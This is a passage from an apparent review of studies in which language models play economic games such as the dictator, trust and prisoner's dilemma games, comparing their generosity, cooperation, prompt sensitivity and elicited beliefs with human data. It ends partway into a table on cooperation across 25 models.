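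In the ultimatum game, the best fit for people and for both chatbots is *b* = 1, which would make them entirely selfish. ChatGPT-4's $50 offer fits a selfish objective because it is nearly always accepted and so earns the proposer a lot. But ChatGPT-4's $50 gift as dictator fits badly with *b* = 1. The same equal split therefore leads to two different weights, whereas the rule "offer half" explains both choices without any weight.

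A second estimate of *b* comes from a model in which players choose better options more often but not always. The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value in dollars. In the prisoner's dilemma this gives *b* = 0.572 for people and 0.568 for ChatGPT-4, although people cooperate 45% of the time and ChatGPT-4 92%. Cooperating changes the value by 400(1 − *b*) − 300*b* = 400 − 700*b* dollars, which is zero at *b* = 4/7, or about 0.571. The estimates are close because the model fixes the scale in dollars, so a difference of two or three dollars is enough to raise the predicted cooperation rate from 50% to about 90%.

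The fitted weight *b* depends on the choice precision, the parameter for how sharply choices favor better options. ChatGPT-4's 91.7% cooperation rate fits *b* = 0.568 with a precision of 1 per dollar, but it fits *b* = 0.5 equally well with a precision of about 0.05. One cooperation rate cannot determine both parameters, so fixing the precision assumes how strongly the model optimizes instead of measuring it.

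The linear formula gives the equal split no special status, so the paper also tries a formula that takes the square roots of the two payoffs before weighting them, which lowers the value of unequal divisions. In the dictator game, the weight on the player's own payoff is then 0.658 for people, 0.582 for ChatGPT-3 and 0.500 for ChatGPT-4. A player who perfectly maximized this formula with those weights would give about $21, $34 and $50. The actual averages are $26, $35 and $50, so in this game the weight is little more than the average gift on a different scale.

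"As if maximizing" is therefore a claim about prediction. A weight fitted in some games is a useful summary of the model's behavior if it predicts choices in new ones, but that doesn't show that the model compares payoffs or that it would find the best option in a harder problem. ChatGPT-4's answers as responder changed when the prompt named a different occupation, even though the payoffs stayed the same, which suggests that a weight describes a model together with its prompt.

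ChatGPT-4 also has smaller errors than people at *b* = 0.5, but this is not good evidence that it optimizes better. The human estimate uses one weight for tens of thousands of people. If some of them perfectly maximize their own payoff and others perfectly maximize equality, no single weight fits them all, so the group appears to make errors even though no individual made one.

### Thirty answers from one subject

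The spread in the human data comes mostly from differences among many people who each chose once (between-person variation), while the spread in ChatGPT-4's data comes from differences among its repeated answers to the same prompt (within-model variation). Mei and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that a chatbot's variation may resemble that of one person asked the same question repeatedly.

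*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) also found that language models' choices varied less than people's. In a trust game, the standard deviation of choices by 82 people was twice that of the 630 to 700 answers from each model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two ways to interpret such results. The model can be treated as a single representative agent, or as a whole population from which each answer is a random draw. ChatGPT-4's narrow spread is a failure under the second interpretation but could be normal under the first.

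Compared with independently drawn people, the 30 equal splits score 68 bits of optimization for equality. But if the 20.6% of people who split equally would do so every time, a fifth of people would match all 30 choices, and the whole series would be worth 2.3 bits, no more than the first choice alone.

More generally, let θ be the probability that a particular person splits equally on any one occasion. The share of people who would do so 30 times in a row is the average of θ³⁰ over the population. Suppose about 23% of people split equally nine times out of ten and everyone else never does. A survey with one choice per person would still find 20.6% equal splits, but the series would provide 6.7 bits of evidence. The survey result would be the same if about 26% of people split equally four times out of five, but the series would then provide 11.6 bits. Researchers can't tell these populations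 apart from one choice per person, so they need to ask the same people again.

### How consistently people repeat their choices

Studies that test the same people more than once mostly find that they are not very consistent. In *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism*, students played a dictator game with €5 in October 2010 and again in May 2011. Their average gift fell from 32.4% to 17.8%, and the correlation between a student's two gifts was 0.327. If each gift is a stable personal tendency plus a random fluctuation, that correlation is the share of the variance that is stable. About two-thirds of the variance would then be fluctuation, and the standard deviation of one student's gifts over time would be about 82% of the standard deviation across the whole class. On these figures, much of the apparent variation between people in one-shot data is variation within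 each person.

Generous choices seem especially unstable. In *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) had 35 people play the same games three times, four weeks apart, and the people who stuck to their choices were mainly the selfish ones. In four of the games, both players started with 500 cents and the dictator could take some or all of the other player's money. The average amount taken rose from 302 cents to 425 and then to 496. In the prisoner's dilemma games, between 54% and 63% of people defected all three times in any given situation, and at most 9% cooperated all three times. Nobody cooperated in every situation all three times.

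The paper gives two possible explanations. People may be generous at first because they think the experimenter expects it, and stop when they see that nobody reacts. Or a generous act may make them feel entitled to be selfish the next time.

This experiment gives a rough lower bound on the score for the 30 equal splits. By the third round, none of the 35 participants kept the 500–500 split in any of the four games. With 95% confidence, the true share who would keep it is below about 8.6%, so a player who keeps choosing equality scores at least 3.5 bits. The participants were a small group of German students playing a somewhat different game, but the result suggests that 2.3 bits is too low.

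Longer and larger studies also found that single games are unreliable measures of a person. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) followed people, initially 1,009, for up to four years. Individual dictator and prisoner's dilemma choices were less stable than a score built from six allocation decisions, and that score was often less stable than personality traits. *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022) had 154 people rate how much they wanted to play each of 16 trust games, in ten sessions over three weeks. Stable differences between people accounted for an estimated 11% of the variation.

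Some evidence does suggest that people's cooperation is stable over time. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) compared people's average cooperation in two sets of games, about four months apart in the Norwegian sample, and rated 70.8% of people in Norway and the United States as highly stable. Its threshold is generous, though, since somebody whose average falls from 50% of the money to 20% still counts as highly stable. The results for groups are more convincing. Norwegians who had given nothing in the first set cooperated about 30% of the time in the second, while those who had given something cooperated about 50% of the time. People do have lasting tendencies, but their choices still vary too much to make 30 identical choices likely.

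None of these studies reproduces ChatGPT-4's situation exactly. A person remembers the earlier rounds, may have thought about them since and may be tired of the game, whereas each chatbot session starts from the same state. The fairest human comparison would be 30 copies of one person playing on the same afternoon, which is impossible. Part of the model's variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The ChatGPT-4 sessions used the default of 1. A lower setting would generally make the answers more uniform without changing what the model had learned in training.

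More sessions would not solve the problem, because they would only measure the same subject more precisely. With 30 equal splits out of 30, we can be 95% confident that ChatGPT-4 gives some other amount at most about 10% of the time, but we can't infer how other models behave. Mei and colleagues later widened the spread by varying the instructions, for example by telling the model that it is naturally generous, but that variation comes from the researchers' prompts.

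The comparison with a whole population is more useful for judging the effect on other people. Mei and colleagues point out that a single chatbot deals with huge numbers of users, so its narrow range of behavior has wide consequences. If 30 recipients face 30 randomly drawn human dictators, about ten of them probably get nothing and the average gift is about $26, whereas all 30 would get $50 each from ChatGPT-4.

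## Five chatbot families and the effect of prompt wording

ChatGPT-4's tendency to split money equally was common among the chatbots of 2024. The rest of its behavior was less typical. Some models changed their choices sharply when only the wording of a game changed.

Xie and colleagues gave Mei and colleagues' prompts to 17 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. They collected 50 valid answers per role from each model and compared them with the same human data. Their main results are for the five flagship models of July 2024.

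### Shared habits and exceptions

Most of the flagship models gave $50 in the dictator game, offered $50 as proposer in the ultimatum game and contributed $10 of their $20 in the public goods game. All five cooperated more often than people did in the prisoner's dilemma.

The clearest exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often split the money equally as dictator but frequently offered between $90 and $99 as proposer in the ultimatum game. In the bomb risk game, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 mostly opened 50 boxes, while GPT-4o opened about 14 on average. Opening 14 boxes earns 14 × 0.86 = 12.04 points on average, or 48% of the highest possible average. GPT-4o could still be choosing well if it is very averse to risk. In Crosetto and Filippin's model, 14 boxes is the best choice for a player who values *x* points at about *x* to the power 0.16. That is extreme caution by human standards, since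 their participants' exponent averaged about 0.85.

In the table, "distance" means the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution. The two error columns show how far each player fell short of maximizing one player's payoff.

| Player | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Distance from people | Error for partner's payoff | Error for own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 0 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
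| GPT-4o | 94% | 24.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 22.3 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 22.2 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 20.7 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 100% | 20.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o, Llama, Claude and Mistral were much closer to one another, at distances of 4.5 to 12.5, than to people. Gemini was about as far from the other chatbots (19.6 to 23.3) as it was from people. Of all 17 models, an old GPT-3.5 snapshot was closest to people, at 17.2, probably because its answers varied more. Llama 3.1 had the highest win rate in the behavioral Turing test, 46.4%, but was farther from people than three of the other four flagships.

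### What "optimization efficiency" measures

Xie and colleagues call a player efficient at an objective if its choices fall only slightly short of the best ones for that objective. As in the earlier ChatGPT study, they square the proportional shortfall, and they average the result across the games. By this measure, chatbots came closer than people to maximizing their partner's payoff but were further from maximizing their own.

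Two games show where these numbers come from. In the dictator game, an equal split has an error of 0.25 for both objectives. People keep more, so their errors are 0.60 for the partner's payoff and 0.11 for their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates maximizes its partner's payoff, so its error for that objective is zero. Against human partners, it would earn about $180, which is 62% less than the roughly $480 a defector would earn and gives an own-payoff error of 0.39.

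"Efficiency" here mostly means generosity. In the dictator game, a player who gave everything away without looking at the payoffs would be perfectly efficient for the partner. The average also depends on which games it includes. As proposers in the ultimatum game, four of the five chatbots came closer than people to maximizing their own payoff, with errors of at most 0.05, compared with 0.15 for people, because people nearly always accept an equal split. Gemini's error in that role was 0.67.

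### Does one objective explain all the games?

For each game, Xie and colleagues plot the player's error at every weighting of its own payoff against the partner's. They measure inconsistency as the average absolute difference between these curves across games. It is 0.114 for people and, among the chatbots, ranges from 0.108 for Mistral to 0.143 for Claude. Xie and colleagues find it notable that some chatbots are less consistent than a population of different people. But averaging over thousands of people can hide inconsistency within each person, so the human figure may understate how inconsistent individuals are.

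Another problem with the measure is that a player with one fixed objective doesn't score zero. For example, a player that perfectly maximizes its own payoff has an error of 1 for the partner's payoff in the dictator game, where the partner gets nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, that error is only 0.50, because a defector's human partner still averages about $165 out of a possible $565. The player's curves for the two games therefore differ even though its objective is the same. The results also depend on the choice of formula. GPT-4o is very slightly less consistent than people when the formula uses the payoffs directly (0.115) and more consistent when it uses their square roots (0.107 against 0.122).

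Gemini's choices are a better test of the single-objective idea. An equal split as dictator and a $95 offer as proposer would both suit a player who maximizes joint payoff, even though they look contradictory. Every dictator gift leaves the joint payoff at $100, and in the ultimatum game only a rejection can lower it, so a very high offer is safest. Consistent with this, the fitted weight on own payoff is about 0.50 for Gemini in both roles. But the explanation fails in other games. A joint-payoff maximizer would invest all $100 in the trust game and always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Gemini invested $51.20 on average and cooperated 60% of the time.

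In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to explain their ultimatum offers. The models often justified giving away more than half as a way to secure acceptance. In one answer, Mistral 7B recommended keeping $1 of $10. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its offer.

More recent work suggests that a fitted objective carries over between some tasks but not others. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted language models' preferences together with habits such as short-sighted planning and repeating the last move. A model fitted in one social dilemma helped to predict choices in others, but preferences fitted on standard questionnaires and allocation tasks did not consistently help. This is some evidence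 for a stable tendency within social dilemmas, but a preference weight taken from a dictator-style task is a poor guide to how a language model will act when several aims conflict.

### Rewording the dictator game

All these comparisons used one standard wording for each game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand and gave each to eight models ten times. The default stake was $10. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message) one at a time, with eight settings for each. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into numbers.

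Most models' choices stayed centered on an equal split. When they departed from it, the models usually gave away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B more often kept the larger share. DeepSeek V3's and Claude 3 Haiku's choices hardly changed when the amount, unit or phrasing did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's and Grok 3 mini's were erratic.

Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so an objective based only on the payoffs can't explain the difference, unless both gifts were equally good under that objective. Gemini also gave away a larger share as the amounts grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

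Short system prompts, such as one telling the model that it is an assistant, usually made little difference. The longer prompts that companies use in their products sometimes had a larger effect. DeepSeek's and Grok's system prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini considerably more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. The same model may therefore make different choices in a commercial chatbot than when a researcher queries it directly.

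### Personas and answer formats

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the human data of Mei and colleagues. Each model gave 100 valid answers in five roles. GPT-4o always gave $50 as dictator and always accepted $1 as responder. DeepSeek always contributed half of its money to the public good and always opened 50 boxes. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, varied more. On the same scale, the standard deviation of choices was 0.231 for humans, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek.

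The researchers then assigned the models 14 personas, such as an age group or an occupation. The persona significantly changed the model's average choice in 35.7% of the comparisons. Occupations did so more often (48.3%) than other traits (26.3%), and choices in the responder role were the most sensitive to the persona. Replacing the open question with a list of 21 options changed the average in 11 of 20 cases (55%).

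These percentages count statistically significant changes but don't measure their size. When a model gives almost the same answer 100 times, even a shift of a dollar or two can be significant. The list also changed which answers were available, as well as the format. In every game except the public goods game, the options were five units apart, so GPT-4o could no longer choose its usual $1 as responder.

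### When the story changes along with the words

Some rewordings keep the payoffs the same but add information about the situation. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs cooperation rates from the charts of a 2024 experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari. In a prisoner's dilemma presented as a business meeting, GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 sessions. When the prompt described friends looking for a compromise, it cooperated in about 98.7% of sessions. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate rose much less, from 8.7% to 32.3%.

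A model's offer can also depend on whose money is at stake. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but an estimated 20% when it advised a person in the same position. One could defend this change, since an adviser has a duty to the client and a chatbot has no use for money, but it means that a single number can't describe the model's generosity.

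Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most generous proposer among the five flagships but the least generous of ten models in another experiment. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reused instructions from a study in Northeast India. The instructions explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer keeps the most by making the lowest offer. Gemini offered about 2% on average, compared with 19% for people who had read the same explanation. The explanation may not account for the whole change, because the stakes were in rupees and the prompt opened by asking for a humanlike answer. When the researchers repeated that request near the end of the prompt, seven of the ten models raised their offers.

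### How well a fitted rule survives rewording

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically with four small or mid-sized models. For each of seven tasks, they wrote 40 versions with the same payoff structure and varied the amounts within each version. Using some of the versions, they fitted a simple rule that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They then fitted a second rule directly to a version not used in the first fit, and compared the two rules on that version. Their score is 0 if the two rules are interchangeable and 1 if they have nothing in common.

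The average score was 0.05 for choices between lotteries but between 0.46 and 0.53 for the public goods, ultimatum, dictator and trust games. The score is a worst-case measure, and a small, consistent shift in the predicted amounts can make it high, so 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the choices changed. Even so, the gap between lotteries and sharing games is large. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the overall average from 0.373 to 0.326 but raised the score for the ultimatum game.

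A player that maximizes an objective based only on payoffs, and has a single best option, would make the same choice however the prompt is worded. If a chatbot's choices change with the wording, that is evidence that it isn't such a player. The evidence is weaker when several options are equally good, as they are for a dictator who cares only about the joint payoff.

Not every rewording changes a model's choices. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project and ran the new version only once. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated at a high rate, and OpenAI's o1-mini still leaned strongly towards defection. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ultimatum game results stayed similar after another model rewrote the system prompts. However, those prompts cast the proposer as greedy, which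 left less room for the phrasing to affect the results.

### What a rank is worth when wording moves it

GPT-4 lands at opposite ends of the human ranking in the business and friends versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Against the human choices collected by Mei and colleagues, constant defection gets the highest score for own payoff (0.9 bits) and constant cooperation gets the lowest (0 bits).

Averaging over wordings doesn't necessarily help. Pooling GPT-4's answers to the two stories in equal parts gives a cooperation rate of 49%, close to the human rate of 45%. The pooled answers look like those of an ordinary group of people, even though GPT-4 almost always made the same choice within each story.

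A rank is best read as describing a model and a prompt together. To draw conclusions about the model alone, researchers need to test a sample of wordings, and the number of wordings limits what they can conclude. Suppose a model answers each of Einwiller and colleagues' ten versions ten times and always gives exactly half. Those 100 answers cover only ten wordings. If the ten were a random sample of neutral wordings, researchers could be 95% confident only that the model departs from an equal split in fewer than about 26% of such wordings.

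DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku come close to that kind of stability, so their ranks in the dictator game are more informative than Gemini's. However, a model that followed a fixed rule of giving half would be just as stable.

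## What twenty models expect in the trust game

In the trust game, unlike the dictator game, the best choice depends on what the player expects from the other side. Suppose an investor with $10 sends *x* dollars, which triple, and expects the banker to return a share *r* of the tripled amount. The investor's expected payoff is

10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*.

An investor who maximizes this payoff sends all $10 if *r* is above one third and nothing if it is below. Two such investors, one expecting 35% back and the other 30%, have the same objective and optimize equally well, but the first sends $10 and the second sends nothing, which are opposite ends of the human range. An investment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the player's beliefs.

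In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured these beliefs in 20 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. They ran the experiments between November 2025 and January 2026.

### How the chain works

Asking a model what share bankers usually return would produce one number. Yan and colleagues wanted the model's prior, meaning the full range of shares it considers plausible before seeing any evidence and how likely it finds each one. They used a method called iterated in-context learning, which resembles a game of telephone:

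1. The researchers pick a starting share, such as 0.2, and simulate five past exchanges. The investors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the bankers receive $75 in total, and each of those dollars goes back with probability 0.2.
2. The model reads the five exchanges and predicts what fraction of 100 tokens a new banker would return.
3. The researchers use that prediction as the share for simulating five new exchanges. The model sees only the new ones and predicts again.
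4. The chain continues for 30 rounds.

Each model went through 270 chains, 30 from each of nine starting shares between 0.1 and 0.9. The model's predictions after the chains settled form the elicited distribution.

The chains settle because five exchanges are limited evidence, so each prediction moves slightly from the examples towards what the model already expected. In the statistical model that Yan and colleagues use, if a model's prior has their human figures, a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, it counts for as much as about 17 dollars of evidence, against the 75 dollars in the examples. Each round then closes about 18% of the remaining gap between the prediction and the prior mean, leaving less than 2% of the starting gap after 20 rounds. The real chains also typically settled within 20 rounds.

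*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) had adapted the method from experiments on people. The method's mathematics assumes that each participant updates its beliefs correctly and then answers with a random draw from them. If so, the chain visits each possible answer with a frequency equal to its prior probability.

Language models may not answer that way. When Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 ten coin flips at a time and asked it to predict the next hundred, the chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, as they do with people. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no belief in biased coins could produce the same result. If it repeats the proportion it has seen, a chance run of ten heads leads it to predict 100 heads, and the chain stays there. GPT-4o mini behaved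 like this, and the share of its chains that ended in all heads depended on where they had started.

To guard against simple copying, Cui and Yu vary the starting value and check whether the chains end up in the same place. The trust study used nine starting shares, and the chains of all 20 models passed a standard convergence check, which is good evidence that the models weren't simply copying. But in the coin task, GPT-4o also ended up at all heads from every starting point, because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu do not take this to mean that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads.

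The averages of these distributions are more reliable than their widths. Yan and colleagues describe the model's answer as the mean of its updated beliefs, which is not a random draw. If a model with the prior above always reported this mean, its chains would also stop depending on their starting point and would have the right average. But their standard deviation would be about 0.078 instead of 0.114, and all of that spread would come from the researchers' random simulation of the exchanges.

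### How the models compare with people

The human figures come from *Trust games*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin (2011) of 162 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Yan and colleagues compare each model's distribution with the human one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as the model puts more weight on shares that are rare among people. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a divergence of 0.130. Assuming the measure uses natural logarithms, two bell curves as wide as the human distribution have this divergence when their means are about 0.06 apart.

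Other models differed more from people. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 expected bankers to return less than people do on average. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had distributions with two peaks. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark tended to be closer to people, but this was the only significant correlation among the three benchmarks tested, so it could easily be chance.

To check whether the elicited distribution had anything to do with play, the researchers made GPT-4.1 the banker. It saw one past exchange and decided how much to return. They then predicted its decisions by combining that exchange with each of three priors:

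| Prior used for the prediction | Typical error in the share returned | Correlation with GPT-4.1's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human distribution | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's elicited distribution | 0.119 | 0.823 |

The elicited distribution had the smallest error, 26% below the uniform prior's but only 6% below the human distribution's. GPT-4.1's elicited distribution is the closest of any model's to the human one, so GPT-4.1 is a poor case for distinguishing the two. A model with unusual expectations, such as GPT-5.2, would be a better test.

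### Is this distribution comparable with a human population?

Eliciting a whole distribution from one model seems to address the problem of the 30 identical equal splits, but the human distribution beside it consists of experiment averages rather than individual choices. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, Johnson and Mislin explain that each data point is the average of an entire experiment, with about 140 players. In that version, the average share returned ranged from 17% to 56% across experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.094. The 0.114 in the later comparison appears to be the same kind of figure.

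Individual bankers behave differently from these averages. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) studied 7,236 people from representative samples in six countries in *The determinants of trust*. When the investor sent half of the endowment, bankers' choices had two peaks, one where the investor just breaks even and one where both players finish with the same amount. So two peaks in a model's distribution don't necessarily mean it behaves unlike people.

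Experiment averages are the right comparison in one respect. The five simulated bankers in each round of the chain share a single return rate, so the model is in effect estimating a group average. But this compares the model's predictions with what groups of people actually did. Running the same chains with people and comparing their predictions with the model's would be a closer match.

Repeated answers are still better evidence about a model's own choices, because a model could expect bankers to return anything from 10% to 70% and still return exactly half every time it plays the banker. Like repeated answers, the 270 chains all come from one subject.

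GPT-4.1's expectations also depend on the prompt. When Yan and colleagues described the investor as a particular public figure or as someone in a particular role, the average share that GPT-4.1 expected the investor to get back ranged from 0.298 to 0.447, a gap wider than the human standard deviation. Perceived warmth mattered most. The expected share was about 0.18 for an investor described as neither warm nor competent, 0.20 for one described as only competent, 0.35 for only warm and 0.45 for both. A formula based on these four cases and GPT-4.1's ratings of each person's warmth and competence accounted for 81% of the variation among the more realistic descriptions. It gives an expected share of about 0.30 for Elon Musk and 0.43 for Mahatma Gandhi.

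### Expected returns or generosity

An investor may send a large amount because it expects a large return or because it wants the banker to have more money. The economist James Cox separated the two motives by adding a dictator game in which the gift triples, as in the trust game, but the recipient cannot send anything back. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie (not the Xie of the five-family comparison), Chen and colleagues (2024) had several models of the time play both games as 53 characters that GPT-4 had written.

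| Player | Sent in the trust game | Given in the matching dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 |
| GPT-4 | $6.90 | $6.30 | $0.60 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, since it also sent more when a return was possible. But the possibility of a return accounts for 40% of what people sent and only about 9% of what GPT-4 sent. On these figures, GPT-4's larger investment reflects generosity, or a norm of giving, much more than optimism about the banker. Llama 2 13B did not send more when a return was possible.

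Another pair of games keeps the possible return but fixes the player's expectations by stating the odds. The player can keep a sure amount or take a risk with a 46% chance of success. In one version success depends on another person's decision, and in the other it is a plain gamble. Among people, 54% took the risk on a person and 29% took the gamble. For GPT-4's characters, the figures were 72% and 21%. A player who accepts the stated odds and cares only about its own money would treat the two versions alike, so the gap must come from something else, such as a preference for showing trust.

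Generosity also helps explain how much people invest in trust games. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, the amount a person gave in an ordinary dictator game explained 12.5% of the variation in trust-game investments, while the return they expected explained 6.6%. 82% of the variation remained unexplained even after adding risk tolerance, personal characteristics and country.

### Learning from a partner

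If expected returns drive investments, a good return in one round should lead to a larger investment in the next. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* tested this in six-round games with the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, queried between November 2023 and January 2024. When a banker returned 10 percentage points more, human investors raised their next investment by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4's and Bard's investments hardly changed, and Claude's fell by about 2 points.

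The models looked more human in the one-shot game, where they and the 82 human participants invested about half of their points. As bankers, the models returned 23% to 32% of everything they held, including their own starting points, compared with 17% for people. In the first round of the repeated game, people returned 34%, twice their share in the one-shot game. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Claude and Bard returned only 17% to 21%. Matching the average human investment in one game did not predict how a model would act as banker or over several rounds.

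The missing reaction could mean that the models did not update their beliefs, or that their investments did not depend on beliefs. The design may also have contributed. Each model played both sides and produced several games in one reply, so it never had to learn how a partner would behave.

### Changing what a model has read about people

The studies so far measure the expectations a model already has. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed those expectations by training copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about why people use AI chatbots. In the "prosocial" set, most users want to help others, and in the "antisocial" set, most want to exploit them. Both sets covered the same tasks and settings, and none of the articles needed to mention a trust game.

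With no information about the banker's past behavior, the prosocial copies expected larger returns from people, AI users and AI agents than the antisocial copies did. They also sent more to people and AI users. The change in belief seems to have led to the change in choice, though two further comparisons make this less certain.

In one of them, the researchers showed the antisocial copies ten past exchanges in which the banker had returned little. The copies sent $0.08 of their $10 when the banker was a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The record gives no reason to expect a profit in either case, and whatever the device did not return still went to another participant. An objective based on the two players' payoffs therefore cannot explain the difference unless the model expected the device to return much more than it had before. Kumar and colleagues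 read the result as distrust of people.

The other comparison used ten exchanges with a generous banker, described as an AI user. Both the prosocial and antisocial copies predicted that sending the full $10 would bring back about $15, so an investor maximizing its expected payoff would have sent everything. The prosocial copies sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones $3.70. Either the training had changed the models' aims as well as their expectations, or the forecasts they gave in a separate prompt were not the beliefs behind their choices. The prosocial copies also gave AI users more in the tripled dictator game, which is some support for a change in aims, although the antisocial copies varied considerably between training runs.

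In a second model, too, choices did not follow forecasts. After the same training, the antisocial copies of OLMo 3.1 32B predicted slightly more money back from the full $10 than the prosocial copies did ($13.20 against $12.60), but sent an unfamiliar person $1.10, compared with $3.40 for the prosocial copies.

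## Cooperation across 25 models and several generations

Most chatbots of 2023 and 2024 cooperated more than people did. ChatGPT-4, for example, cooperated in 91.7% of its first moves. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often did not cooperate more than people. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, and ran each game 100 times per model.

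Each game lasted one round. Players started with 100 points, except for the dictator's partner, who started with none. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player either kept the 100 points or gave them to the partner, who received 200. In the public goods game, four players each kept their points or put them into a pool that doubled and was then split equally.

| Model | Dictator: average gift | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation |
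|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48.8 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32.1 | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning model gave less in the dictator game in all four pairs. Cooperation fell sharply only in the OpenAI and Google pairs, since DeepSeek V3 already defected without reasoning and Claude kept cooperating with extended thinking on. The Claude pair isolates the effect of reasoning best, because extended thinking is a setting on a single model, whereas the other developers may have changed much else in training.

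Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason through a fixed number of steps before choosing in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen, with most of the drop occurring in the first five or six steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The game instructions did not include that aim, so the experiment doesn't show that more thinking about the same objective leads to defection.

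Groups of reasoning models earned little when their members chose selfishly. In ten-round public goods games, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they played in the same group, but groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players.

Maximizing its own payoff also doesn't explain all the choices of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. R1 defected in all 200 trials of the two cooperation games, but as dictator it gave away 27.6 points on average, close to the human average of about 26. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff doesn't explain these choices either. A dictator who gives anything must value a point for the partner at least as much as a point of its own, and such a player would cooperate, giving up 100 points so that the partner gets 200. R1's choices could still fit a player that has some preference for equality and expects its partner to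 defect, because defecting then leaves both players with 100.

### Affonso's comparison of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games ran for ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds, showed the full history and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F. In the main prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got none.

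Each model's cooperation rate is an average over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other social dilemmas. The rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
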